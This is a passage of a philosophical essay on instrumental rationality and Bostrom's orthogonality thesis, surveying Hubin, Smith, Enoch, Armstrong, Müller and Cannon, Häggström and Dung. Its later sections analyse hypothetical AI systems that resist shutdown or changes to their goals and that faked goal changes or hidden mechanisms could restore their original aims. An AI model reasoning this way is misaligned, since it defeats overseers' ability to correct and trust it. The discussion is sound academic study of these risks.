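*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) compares the theory it attacks to the king in *The Little Prince*. The king tolerates no disobedience, so he commands only what his subjects are going to do anyway. As a result, nobody disobeys him, but he has no authority. When the little prince can't help yawning, the king orders him to yawn. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight.

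Hubin agrees that a theory of rationality would be just as empty if it defined preferences by behaviour. He imagines a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays to use the jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the pool, and then pays to go back to the jacuzzi. He has behaved just like the academic who paid the dean three times and ended up with her original contract, yet he isn't irrational. We can call her irrational and not him only if what people want isn't the same as what they do. But a Humean can accept this. If desires are inner states that usually cause certain behaviour, Jack can really want to marry and still fail to take the means.

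Hubin also doubts that a rule must be one a person could break on the particular occasion. The electric shocks in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments weren't real, so pressing the button would have hurt nobody. A subject who refused to press it because he wouldn't hurt an innocent person was still guided by a rule against doing so.

A remaining worry is that Humeans can explain only how reasons pass from ends to means, not where those reasons come from. Hubin thinks this misunderstands the theory. A Humean can say that the requirement concerns how Jack's attitudes fit together. He should either take the medicine or give up his plan to marry, just as Ravi should give up one of his two beliefs about taxes. Jack's mistake needn't depend on there being an end that everyone must have, any more than Ravi's depends on there being a belief about taxes that everyone must hold.

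Korsgaard could ask why Jack should care whether his attitudes fit together. But her required ends wouldn't answer that question, because if Jack doubts that he should take the means to his ends, he can also doubt that he should take the means to a required end. Even if Jack must see some reason to marry, it doesn't follow that reason requires him, or anyone else, to have that end.

Another Humean response is to give up the requirement. *Against All Reason?* says that a norm about means must be one that we could reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also break. It argues that no interpretation of the norm, including Korsgaard's, meets both conditions, and that desires explain why people ought to take particular means. This position is consistent, and perhaps closer to Hume, but it gives up the idea that reason itself condemns Jack.

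### What would an ideal agent want?

Smith once hoped that all ideal deliberators would converge on the same ultimate ends. He now defends constitutivism, the view that some norms or ends bind every agent because they are part of what it is to be an agent. He argues that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A parasite, for example, lives at its host's expense, and the more successfully it does so, the better a parasite it is. Smith thinks agents are also such a kind. On his view, an ideal agent does what she has reason to do in every situation she might face, and does not do so merely by accident.

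Smith first considers a Humean ideal agent, who has the knowledge of means and the coherent desires that Smith's earlier theory required, and adds self-control. For example, whenever the agent notices that he is about to act against his own judgement, he might pinch himself, and the pain might bring his desires into line with that judgement.

Even this agent could easily fail to do what he has reason to do. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, for example, might make a booking on Monday that stops him from doing what he has every reason to do on Tuesday. Smith thinks that two further desires would prevent this sort of conflict:

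- **A desire to help.** The agent wants to go on having the capacities to find out about means and to satisfy his desires. Without these, he couldn't act on his later reasons at all.
- **A desire not to interfere.** He doesn't want to obstruct his own later use of those capacities, unless his later self would be using them to obstruct a still later one.

A Humean can stipulate that an ideal agent has both desires, but he can't criticise anyone for lacking them, because a person's desires can be coherent without them. Smith finds it paradoxical that someone could lack what an ideal agent needs and still be immune to criticism, so he proposes that lacking either desire is itself a fault. If an ideal agent lost the desire not to interfere, he would recognise the fault, and his self-control would restrain him.

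In this argument, coherence requires the agent to fit these two desires together with his others and to weigh them when they conflict, but it doesn't supply them. Smith derives them from the idea that an ideal agent's success shouldn't depend on luck.

So far the agent is concerned only with himself, but other people can also stop him from doing what he has reason to do. A Humean ideal agent is safe from them only if their desires happen to suit his, he can dominate them, or he lives out of their reach, and any of these could easily change. Smith therefore extends both desires to cover everyone, and adds that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. Each wants all agents to have the capacities they need, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them unless that person's success would require interfering with others.

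The extension to other people is the weakest part of Smith's argument. Caligula would be more secure if other people didn't want to interfere with him, but it doesn't follow that he must want not to interfere with them. He might do best if everyone else were considerate and he wasn't. Smith rules this out by counting agents as ideal only if their companions are ideal too. But it is hard to see why the quality of an agent should depend on his companions, since we wouldn't judge a parasite by the quality of the parasites around it.

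The test of robustness may also favour theories that make people's reasons easy to act on. If people had reason only to twiddle their thumbs, ideal agents would hardly ever fail. Smith says that a better theory must also explain at least as much as its rivals, which probably rules out this theory. But then we need some idea beforehand of what a theory of reasons has to explain. Smith claims only that his account is better than the Humean one, and leaves the argument that it is the best for later work.

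### "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent"

David Enoch, in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), objects to every theory of this kind. The rules of chess specify how a knight moves, but they bind only people who have a reason to play, and the rules don't supply that reason. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim supposedly essential to agents. Korsgaard holds that nobody can act without trying to make himself into a unified self, which she calls self-constitution. The shmagent can reply that he doesn't care whether his movements count as actions. He would need a reason to be an agent, which the nature of agency can't provide.

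Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that people exercise agency even when they take up, play or give up a game such as chess. They can ask whether chess is worth playing without playing it, but they can't ask whether it is worth being an agent without exercising agency, because looking for reasons already exercises it. So if the shmagent is really arguing with us, he is an agent. If he is completely indifferent to reasons, he isn't challenging anyone, and his words carry no weight as an objection.

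Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents, by falling asleep or by killing themselves. But a person considering suicide is still weighing reasons, and if she decides on it, she has to take the means to that end.

Enoch had suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency under protest, like someone forced to play chess at gunpoint. Ferrero answers that this person may only be pretending to play chess, but she is pretending on purpose, and nobody can pretend on purpose to be an agent without being one.

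Enoch later objected that this reply defeats the shmagent without solving the problem. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the mind. She may look foolish, but if her argument is good, everyone else who writes papers still has to answer it. Enoch's objection seems right, but he would then need an argument that agents have to take seriously by their own standards, and the mere possibility of a shmagent isn't one.

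Ferrero also does not claim to prove that we have reason to be agents. He notes that it would be very odd to discover that we had none. Anyone who discovered this would have to respond by immediately ceasing to respond to reasons, but any step she took to do so would itself be a response to a reason. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, constitutivists don't need such a proof, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. Likewise, a toothache can give someone a reason to see the dentist even if she has no reason to have the toothache.

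### How much moral content is there?

The agency that Ferrero shows to be inescapable is the capacity to act on what one takes to be reasons, and to ask for and give reasons. Caligula has this capacity. He can explain why he prefers one torture to another, and he can change his plans when someone points out a more painful method. So his inability to escape agency doesn't count against his ultimate end. Ferrero doesn't try to derive particular norms from this general idea of agency, and he suspects that it is too thin to support them.

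Constitutivists could derive more ends from a richer account of agency, but people might then be able to do without some of what it includes. Someone who acts for reasons but has no interest in self-constitution can say that Korsgaard has misdescribed agency, and Ferrero's argument doesn't show that he is wrong. Smith has a similar difficulty, because on his account Caligula is an agent, though a bad one. Caligula can ask why he should care about being a good one, and the fact that he can't help being an agent of some sort doesn't answer his question. Smith would reply that what Caligula has reason to do just is what his ideal counterpart would want him to do, but then we still need to know whether an ideal counterpart must care about other people.

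If Smith is right about that, his theory has definite moral content, and he intends it to apply to every possible reflective agent, human or not. It implies that Caligula is wrong to interfere with his victims. It gives Jack a reason to take his medicine even if he has no wedding plans, because he must be alive to have any capacities. It also implies that the Tuesday man is wrong to do what he does on Monday to his later self, whether or not Parfit is right that agony is bad in itself.

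Smith admits that his argument leaves it very vague what the reasons to help and not to interfere require, and how much each should count. He thinks people will have to settle this partly by agreeing on social rules. Beyond these reasons, he says, people may do whatever they want, and he no longer minds if what they want is arbitrary. The mud collector would have to care about other people's capacities as well as mud, and she couldn't flood a village to get more of it. But if she left her neighbours alone and helped them when they needed it, Smith wouldn't object to her spending the rest of her time filling saucers with mud.

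## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and does it need Hume?

Smith thinks that an agent who doesn't care about other people's capacities is a bad agent, but he agrees that such agents can exist. Nick Bostrom's thesis is only about which agents can exist. Bostrom (2012) proposes in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He wants readers to stop assuming that a clever machine would have motives like theirs. He thinks that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, different as they seem to us, would be close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. Even an alien would presumably have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or its young. An artificial mind needn't care about any of these, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

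Bostrom's best-known example is a system whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a paper he wrote in 2003. In the usual story, the system becomes extremely intelligent and turns the whole world, including all the people, into paperclips.

By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. A system has a goal only if the goal is connected to the way it makes decisions, and this connection may take some intelligence. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

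Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post that compares the two texts, argues that the constraints, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis because they rule out vast numbers of combinations of intelligence and goals. They do rule out many combinations for simple minds, since a thermostat could not have a goal as complex as reforming the tax system. But Bostrom is mainly interested in very intelligent minds.

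Armstrong agrees in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower one. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

### One search, two choices

Suppose a planning program runs a paperclip factory beside a river, and a chemical tank has started to leak. The program can run the factory at full speed, run it at half speed, or mend the tank first and run the factory in the time left. The table gives the program's probabilities for the possible outcomes and the utilities that two versions of the program assign to them.

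| Outcome | Full speed | Half speed | Mend first | Utility, version 1 | Utility, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes of paperclips, clean river | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 tonnes of paperclips, poisoned river | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 tonnes of paperclips, clean river | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | 90 |
| 4 tonnes of paperclips, poisoned river | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Version 1 values only tonnes of paperclips. Full speed has an expected utility of 10, half speed has 4, and mending the tank has 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, so it runs at full speed. Version 2 gives most weight to the river. Full speed has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, half speed has 0.9 × 90 = 81, and mending the tank has 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96, so it mends the tank. The two versions make the same predictions and search the same options in the same way, so neither is the better planner. They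 differ only in the utilities they assign to the outcomes, shown in the last two columns.

Now suppose both versions learn that the town will close the factory if the river is poisoned, which would limit output to 2 tonnes of paperclips. For version 1, full speed is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, half speed is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, and mending the tank is still worth 7.6, so version 1 now mends the tank too. A clean river is only an instrumental end for it, though an observer might think it cares about the river itself.

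### Paperclips for pay

The factory program is very simple, and one might doubt that anything much cleverer could work in the same way. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry whose editors include the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, tries to remove this doubt with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have to work out how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for plans that would produce a lot, which would not be especially difficult. We would also remember to eat and to do useful research, since both would help us make more paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same questions, and if we can answer them for money, it seems that such an agent could answer them without being paid.

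Arbital distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weak version is that some possible agent pursues paperclips intelligently. The strong version adds that this agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than working out how to achieve it. (Some goals are hopeless for anyone, paid or not, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.)

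The strong version would be false if a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only by having a blind spot about how pointless paperclips are, and if that blind spot also made it a worse planner. People working for the aliens would need no blind spot, because they would know what the money was for. Platts would probably say that nobody can plan flexibly without some such idea of what the goal is good for. But the factory program and the mud collector compare their options without any such idea, and it is hard to see why a more elaborate planner would need one.

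*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different doubt. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is never separate from values. It concludes that stories about paperclip maximisers are highly unrealistic. The premise is plausible. Version 1 of the factory program, for instance, would have had no reason to test the water until the town threatened to close the factory. But this shows only that what an agent learns depends on its goals, whatever they are. A paperclip maximiser would presumably learn a lot of metallurgy, as well as less obviously relevant subjects such as physics, because it could see as well as we can that they would help it make paperclips.

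*The Obliqueness Thesis*, a post on LessWrong, makes a better objection to the strong version. It points out that the story about the aliens replaces a strange desire with a strange belief. As Lewis's exchange argument showed, different combinations of belief and value can produce the same choices. But people's beliefs change as they become more intelligent, so the people making paperclips for aliens would keep revising their opinions about whether the aliens were honest and what counted as a paperclip. If beliefs and values can substitute for each other, the post argues, we shouldn't expect a mind to divide neatly into beliefs that improve and goals that stay fixed. The concept of a paperclip may not even have a clear place in a more advanced physics.

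On this view, greater intelligence changes an agent's values somewhat but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones. Some combinations of intelligence and goal would then be much more natural than others, contrary to the strong version of the thesis. The weak version still mostly holds, though the post suggests that some goals may make no sense to an agent that understands the world well enough.

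In a comment on the Arbital entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano also doubts that every goal could be pursued with equal efficiency. A system with a complicated goal might have to use some of its resources to keep its internal processes directed at that goal, while a system whose only goal was to spread could avoid this. He thinks human values are more likely to have this disadvantage than the goal of making paperclips, so a failure of orthogonality might be bad for us. But a small disadvantage needn't matter much. He estimates that if the productivity of rival projects typically varies by a factor of two, a project that is 5 per cent less productive on average would still come out ahead about 48 per cent of the time.

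### Three ways to do without Hume

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents the thesis alongside Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. Bostrom compares the thesis with the Humean theory of motivation, because that theory would help to answer the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is good and so acquire good motives. If belief alone never moves anyone to act, the system could make this discovery and still act as it did before.

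But the Humean theory doesn't quite guarantee this, because it is compatible with Nagel's view that a belief can produce a new desire. Answering the objection also requires denying that every sufficiently intelligent mind would come to desire whatever it believed to be good.

Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false, and gives three ways in which this might happen.

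**Overriding desires.** Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have stronger desires that outweigh them. A paperclip maximiser could believe that killing people is wrong and feel some reluctance to do it, but want paperclips more. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) questions whether this is possible, because a moral belief that motivates at all would probably motivate very strongly. But people often act against moral beliefs that seem to motivate them to some degree. A more serious problem is that this defence supports less than the thesis claims. If the system's moral belief also moved it to avoid killing for its own sake, making paperclips would be its strongest goal but not its only one.

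**Intelligence without the motivating beliefs.** A system might never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it, however intelligent it is. The blog post objects that more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, which good means-ends reasoning surely requires. Such reasoning does require accurate beliefs about what will lead to what. The factory program may need to predict that the townspeople will call it wrong to poison the river, and what they will do about it, but it can do this without a view on whether they are right. A moral realist could answer that people hold some of their moral beliefs because those beliefs are true, so nobody could predict people really well without knowing what is right. This is possible, but psychology and history seem to explain people's moral beliefs well enough for planning. This defence seems to be the best of the three.

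**A system with nothing like beliefs and desires.** Perhaps someone could build a system so alien that the words "belief" and "desire" didn't apply to it, but that still pursued whatever goal its builders chose. According to the blog post, this merely restates the thesis. That criticism is fair, since Bostrom has to assume that such a system could have any goal. There may also be fewer systems like this than he thinks. Lewis, for one, might well attribute beliefs and desires to anything that steered successfully towards paperclips in a wide range of circumstances. But the defence does help against Anscombe. Even if nobody can want paperclips without seeing some good in them, a system could still choose whichever plan would produce the most paperclips, and Bostrom needn't insist that it wants them.

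Bostrom also replies to people who think that reason requires certain ends. He takes no side on Parfit's claim that it is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Someone with this attitude could still be a superb planner, and that is enough to count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense. He adds that even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and be moved by, a system could lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them and still be excellent at predicting and planning.

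So a philosopher can accept both the orthogonality thesis and Parfit's account of reasons. Parfit could call a paperclip maximiser irrational, and Smith could call it a defective agent, without denying that someone might build one. Hume claimed that the preference in his scratched finger example is not contrary to reason, but Bostrom only needs to claim that having such a preference wouldn't make anyone worse at planning.

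But he can't accept both that anyone who understands what is right is moved to do it and that enough skill at planning always brings that understanding. Arbital points out that someone could keep the first view by saying that a paperclip maximiser doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it can predict exactly what people will say about it. But then this lack of understanding wouldn't make the machine any less powerful.

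### What does someone who denies the thesis have to accept?

Armstrong tries to avoid these philosophical disputes by asking which algorithms are possible. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that gets as much reward as possible in any environment it can learn about. No real computer could run it, but in theory it works with any reward signal. In *General purpose intelligence*, a forum version of the paper, Armstrong writes that the thesis "seems trivially true" for such agents. However, Arbital notes that AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, can have goals only about what it senses, such as the reward signal itself. If it gets a reward whenever a camera shows a paperclip, its goal is the reward and not the paperclip.

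Armstrong next imagines a super-agent with unlimited resources that tries to design a smaller agent to pursue its goal in our world. If it succeeds, an intelligent agent with that goal can exist here, even though the designer can't. He concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must think there is some goal G such that:

- no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world;
- a designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence would fail to produce one;
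- a human society that badly wanted to produce one would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources;
- no training by rewards and no course of evolution could produce one;
- a well-resourced human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so.

He thinks the last of these conflicts with everything we know about human nature. People can be made to work towards almost any goal. But if they pursue G because someone has threatened or paid them, G is only an instrumental end for them.

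Armstrong responds with a separate argument about a person with a gun to his head. This person's ultimate end is to stay alive, but he will put all his intelligence into whatever the gunman demands. Armstrong proposes building both roles into one machine. One part checks whether the machine is making progress towards goal G and threatens to erase the other part if not. The other part's only goal is to survive. Armstrong informally defines having a goal as reaching similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so by his definition the machine as a whole has goal G.

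Anscombe would probably deny that this machine wants G for its own sake, since no part of it sees anything good in G. She may be right about the word "wants", but that would not change how many paperclips the machine makes. Armstrong's definition of a goal is as undemanding as his definition of intelligence, and the argument depends on both definitions.

He extends the range of possible goals in several other ways. If designers give an AI an explicit utility function, as with the factory program, they can replace it with another. They could also copy the goals of anyone who has ever lived, including saints, serial killers and foot fetishists. Or they could build an "anti-agent", whose only aim is to frustrate somebody else's plans.

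An opponent may accept all this for AIs about as capable as people, but insist that anything much more intelligent would end up with one of a few goals. Armstrong finds this ridiculous if "intelligent" only means "efficient". He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what different decisions would lead to. If someone attached it to an ordinary AI whose goal was to make paperclips, the two together would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, because the AI could ask the Oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips and choose that one.

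The opponent could reply that a truly superintelligent Oracle would refuse to help. But every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions, so the opponent must explain why nobody could ever use this ability for a different goal. This is a strong argument against the claim that nearly all superintelligences would share a few goals. Armstrong admits that it is weaker against the claim that no superintelligence could have certain kinds of goal.

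### Possible, buildable or likely?

As Bostrom states it, the thesis is mostly about what is logically possible, though people often treat it as a prediction about what AI systems will want. He says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings.

Whether human designers could build such systems is a separate question. Armstrong says that his arguments make it more likely that they could, but don't prove it. Arbital goes further, requiring at least one practical method of building advanced AI that lets the designers choose its goal. A goal might be possible for some mind but unreachable by any method available to people. The environment could also matter. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes the claim that almost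 any pairing of goal and intelligence could exist in some environment from the claim that it could exist in every environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the second claim.

Which goals an AI could have is a separate question from which goals it is likely to have. A printer can print almost any sequence of letters, but nearly all the pages that people print contain words. Similarly, it could be possible for an AI to have almost any goal even if nearly every AI that people built had one of a few. The word "orthogonal" is unhelpful because in statistics it suggests that learning how intelligent a system is would tell us nothing about its goals, and none of the arguments for possibility support that. Bostrom does say that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as maximising paperclips, than one with human-like values. He may be right, but this is a claim about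 engineering, and the thesis doesn't support it.

The thesis is still useful on the modest interpretation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that an AI will care about human welfare. So if most possible goals would give an agent a reason to seek power, then before releasing a system we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. Armstrong similarly says that the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

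### Is the thesis true by definition?

Defining intelligence as skill at finding means may not be enough to show that an intelligent agent can have any end. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* calls Bostrom's reply to Parfit "a dubious definitional game". The paper suggests that anyone very skilled at prediction and planning couldn't remain indifferent to future Tuesdays. If so, Bostrom can't set Parfit's example aside just by defining intelligence as that skill.

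But it would be easy to give the factory program a utility function that ignored whatever happened on Tuesdays, and it would plan as well as before. Perhaps no mind that had learned about the world as people do could keep up such an attitude. If so, that would count against the thesis even on Bostrom's definition. The definition settles that having a worthless goal isn't in itself a lack of intelligence, but it leaves open whether great skill at planning always brings some other change that affects an agent's goals. Arbital likewise says that the thesis would be false if an agent had special difficulty holding on to any goal except being nice.

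The definition of a goal could also make the thesis trivial. A commenter on the Arbital entry asks whether a powerful agent could have circular preferences, like the academic with her three contracts. Defenders tend to say that circular preferences don't count as a goal. But if they excluded every goal that turned out to be incompatible with intelligence, the thesis would be true whatever anyone discovered. Armstrong avoids this by saying in advance which goals he excludes.

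Müller and Cannon think the definition also causes a problem for the usual argument that AI threatens humanity. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control. They argue that the thesis is about instrumental intelligence, while the claim about losing control is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about ethics. If so, the two premises together don't support the conclusion.

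In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any kind of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, and an AI could use its understanding of ethics to make more paperclips. This seems right. Version 1 of the factory program would plan better if it could predict what would outrage the town, and a system good enough at such predictions could be very hard to control. But Müller and Cannon also suspect that a system able to think about ethics would apply it to its own goal, and the definition of intelligence doesn't rule that out.

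## Would a highly intelligent system give up a worthless goal?

Suppose the program running the paperclip factory becomes far more intelligent than any person. It reads everything people have written about ethics, because this helps it predict what will outrage the town. Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't settle whether the program would then carry on making paperclips or conclude that they aren't worth making and stop.

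Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who fear AI have assumed the first answer without defending it. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens the existence of humanity.

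They accept both premises only if the first is about general intelligence, which covers nearly every kind of thinking, and the second is about instrumental intelligence. The conclusion then doesn't follow. General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because the second premise would be true of only part of the machine's intelligence.

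One could try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in a single sense throughout. Müller and Cannon first try general intelligence. The second premise then implies that a mind better than ours at nearly everything could have any goal. But someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, and a mind that surpassed ours should be able to do the same. To resist this, one would have to hold that intelligent agents can't or wouldn't reflect on their goals, would never revise them as a result, or would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

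Müller and Cannon next consider instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any person, has plenty of it but threatens no one, because it deals only with the board. In the frightening stories, a chess computer stops treating the game as its whole problem and works out that it would play better with more electricity, or that killing everyone is the safest way to win. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its view as a general does, they see no reason why it wouldn't also ask whether its goal is worth having.

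A general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war. She has dropped an instrumental end, and she could be very good at judging when to drop such ends without ever asking whether the war was worth winning.

### Which thoughts could the machine have?

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that would do anything to win. People who fear AI expect such a program to think "I cannot win if someone turns me off" and "I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances". Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't equally think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.

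Häggström answers that a thought can be accessible to a machine in two ways. It is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider any thought that we can. But intelligence also involves not believing falsehoods, so some thoughts, such as Häggström's example that the moon is made of green cheese, will be less strongly accessible to a more intelligent machine. The same reasoning should apply to the thought "my goal is worthless", so concluding this shows intelligence only if it is true.

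Whether killing everyone has "negative utility" depends on what the phrase means. Häggström says that to an agent who cares only about winning at Go, it means fewer wins. If killing everyone would leave the number of wins unchanged, the machine is right to reject the thought that doing so has negative utility. This seems too quick, because Müller and Cannon were obviously not talking about the machine's own score, and a superintelligence would know that. But Häggström also considers other meanings, such as that killing everyone would break one of the Ten Commandments, or would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering. The machine could agree with either of these and carry on, because neither is about Go. Müller and Cannon need a meaning on which the thought is true and would also affect the machine's decision.

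### Knowing better and carrying on

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung grants that a superintelligent machine might have a great deal of moral knowledge. It might answer questions about what it ought to do better than anyone, write excellent ethics papers, and be perfectly able to change its own goals. Dung argues that it would still usually have no instrumental reason to change them. If it wants only paperclips, it will judge any change by how many paperclips would result. In a short summary of the paper, Dung compares the machine to a football player who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side and make his old team less likely to win, so giving up the goal would be a mistake by the standard of the goal he has now.

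Dung relies on what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present ultimate ends if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. This doesn't apply to instrumental ends, which it will change whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom thinks that for software this reason is in a sense more basic than the reason to survive. An AI that could copy itself might have little reason to protect one copy if another pursued the same goal.

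Bostrom lists four considerations that could still lead an agent to change its ultimate ends on purpose:

- **Social signalling.** Others may refuse to make a deal with the agent unless they can see that it wants to keep its promises for their own sake.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what its goals are, and it may have reason to please or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** It may want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion, for example.
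- **Storage costs.** Part of its utility function may take up a lot of memory but apply only to situations that will almost certainly never arise.

Only the third looks much like giving up a goal because it is a bad one, and an agent that wanted nothing but paperclips would have no such preference. Häggström made a similar point to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He admits this is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine could have a stable goal of making paperclips.

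Bostrom expects almost any intelligent agent to have several instrumental ends, including goal-content integrity, which means keeping its goals unchanged. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that such claims depend on what it is to promote a goal. He finds that neither of the two kinds of account he considers supports the claim that nearly every superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The claim about keeping one's goals seems easier to defend, since an agent that stops wanting paperclips will usually make fewer of them.

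A more serious problem is that goals can change without anyone deciding to change them. A man who loses interest in his football club doesn't usually weigh up the consequences first. He just finds one season that he no longer cares. According to Dung, defenders of the thesis reason that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the system already has. That is very close to the principle that reasoning produces new desires only from old ones, which Williams and the Humeans also needed and didn't establish. Bostrom can do without this principle, because he claims only that an intelligent system with a worthless goal is possible. But Dung uses his argument to predict that such a system would usually keep its goal, and the principle matters for that prediction.

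The machine could perhaps protect its goal by avoiding certain books, as a believer afraid of losing his faith might. But it would first have to foresee the danger, and until then it has a good reason to read them, because they help it predict people.

Dung considers the objection that people often revise their ultimate ends. He suggests that we might count only basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as human ultimate ends, and people don't revise those. This is hard to accept, because Kate came to pursue surgery for its own sake, and it would be odd to say that she does it as a means to satisfying such drives. Dung's other reply is better. He thinks training may fix the goals of many AI systems by a process that doesn't depend on their reasoning, which might not be true of people.

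### Giving up a goal in order to serve it

Bostrom's first two exceptions can produce large changes in a system's goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* begins with a story about an AI that wants only paperclips. Once it is about as intelligent as its programmers, it realises that they will probably turn it off because its interests clash with theirs. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. When it becomes powerful enough, much later, to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

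The AI changed its goal to get more paperclips made. Suppose that with its original goal, it would have a 10 per cent chance of staying switched on, and would then make 1,000 tonnes. With the new goal, it would have a 90 per cent chance of staying on, but would then make only 500 tonnes. Judged by the original goal, keeping that goal is worth an expected 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 tonnes, and changing it is worth 0.9 × 500 = 450 tonnes.

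According to the paper, most changes of this kind require three conditions. The AI must expect to do better by its old utility function if it adopts the new one. It must care how other agents will treat it. And those agents must be able to observe its utility function, at least in part, because otherwise they wouldn't treat it differently. The AI would do better still if it could fool everyone into thinking it had changed, or hide a mechanism that would later restore its old goal. Other agents know this, so the AI may have to make its code easier to inspect before they will believe it.

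These bargains can go badly wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their new goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change it accepted was sensible by the goal it had at the time. It should have made the first change on the condition that it would never accept another that was bad by its original goal.

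The paper suggests that if many AIs were rivals and the slightest disadvantage were fatal, all the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, the one best for influencing the others. More intelligent AIs would also understand bargains with their rivals better, so an AI's goal would depend partly on its intelligence.

That counts only against what the paper calls the strong thesis, which says that nearly any pairing of goal and intelligence could exist in every environment. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no need to bargain, and the paper accepts that the full thesis applies there. These changes also don't depend on the original goal being worthless, since an AI that wanted only to cure toothache would have the same reasons to compromise.

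### If there are moral truths to find

Moral realists think that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone wants. They can argue that intelligence would lead a machine more directly to give up the goal of making paperclips.

1. Some things, such as happiness, are worth pursuing, and paperclips are not.
2. A mind intelligent enough to discover other difficult truths would discover this one too.
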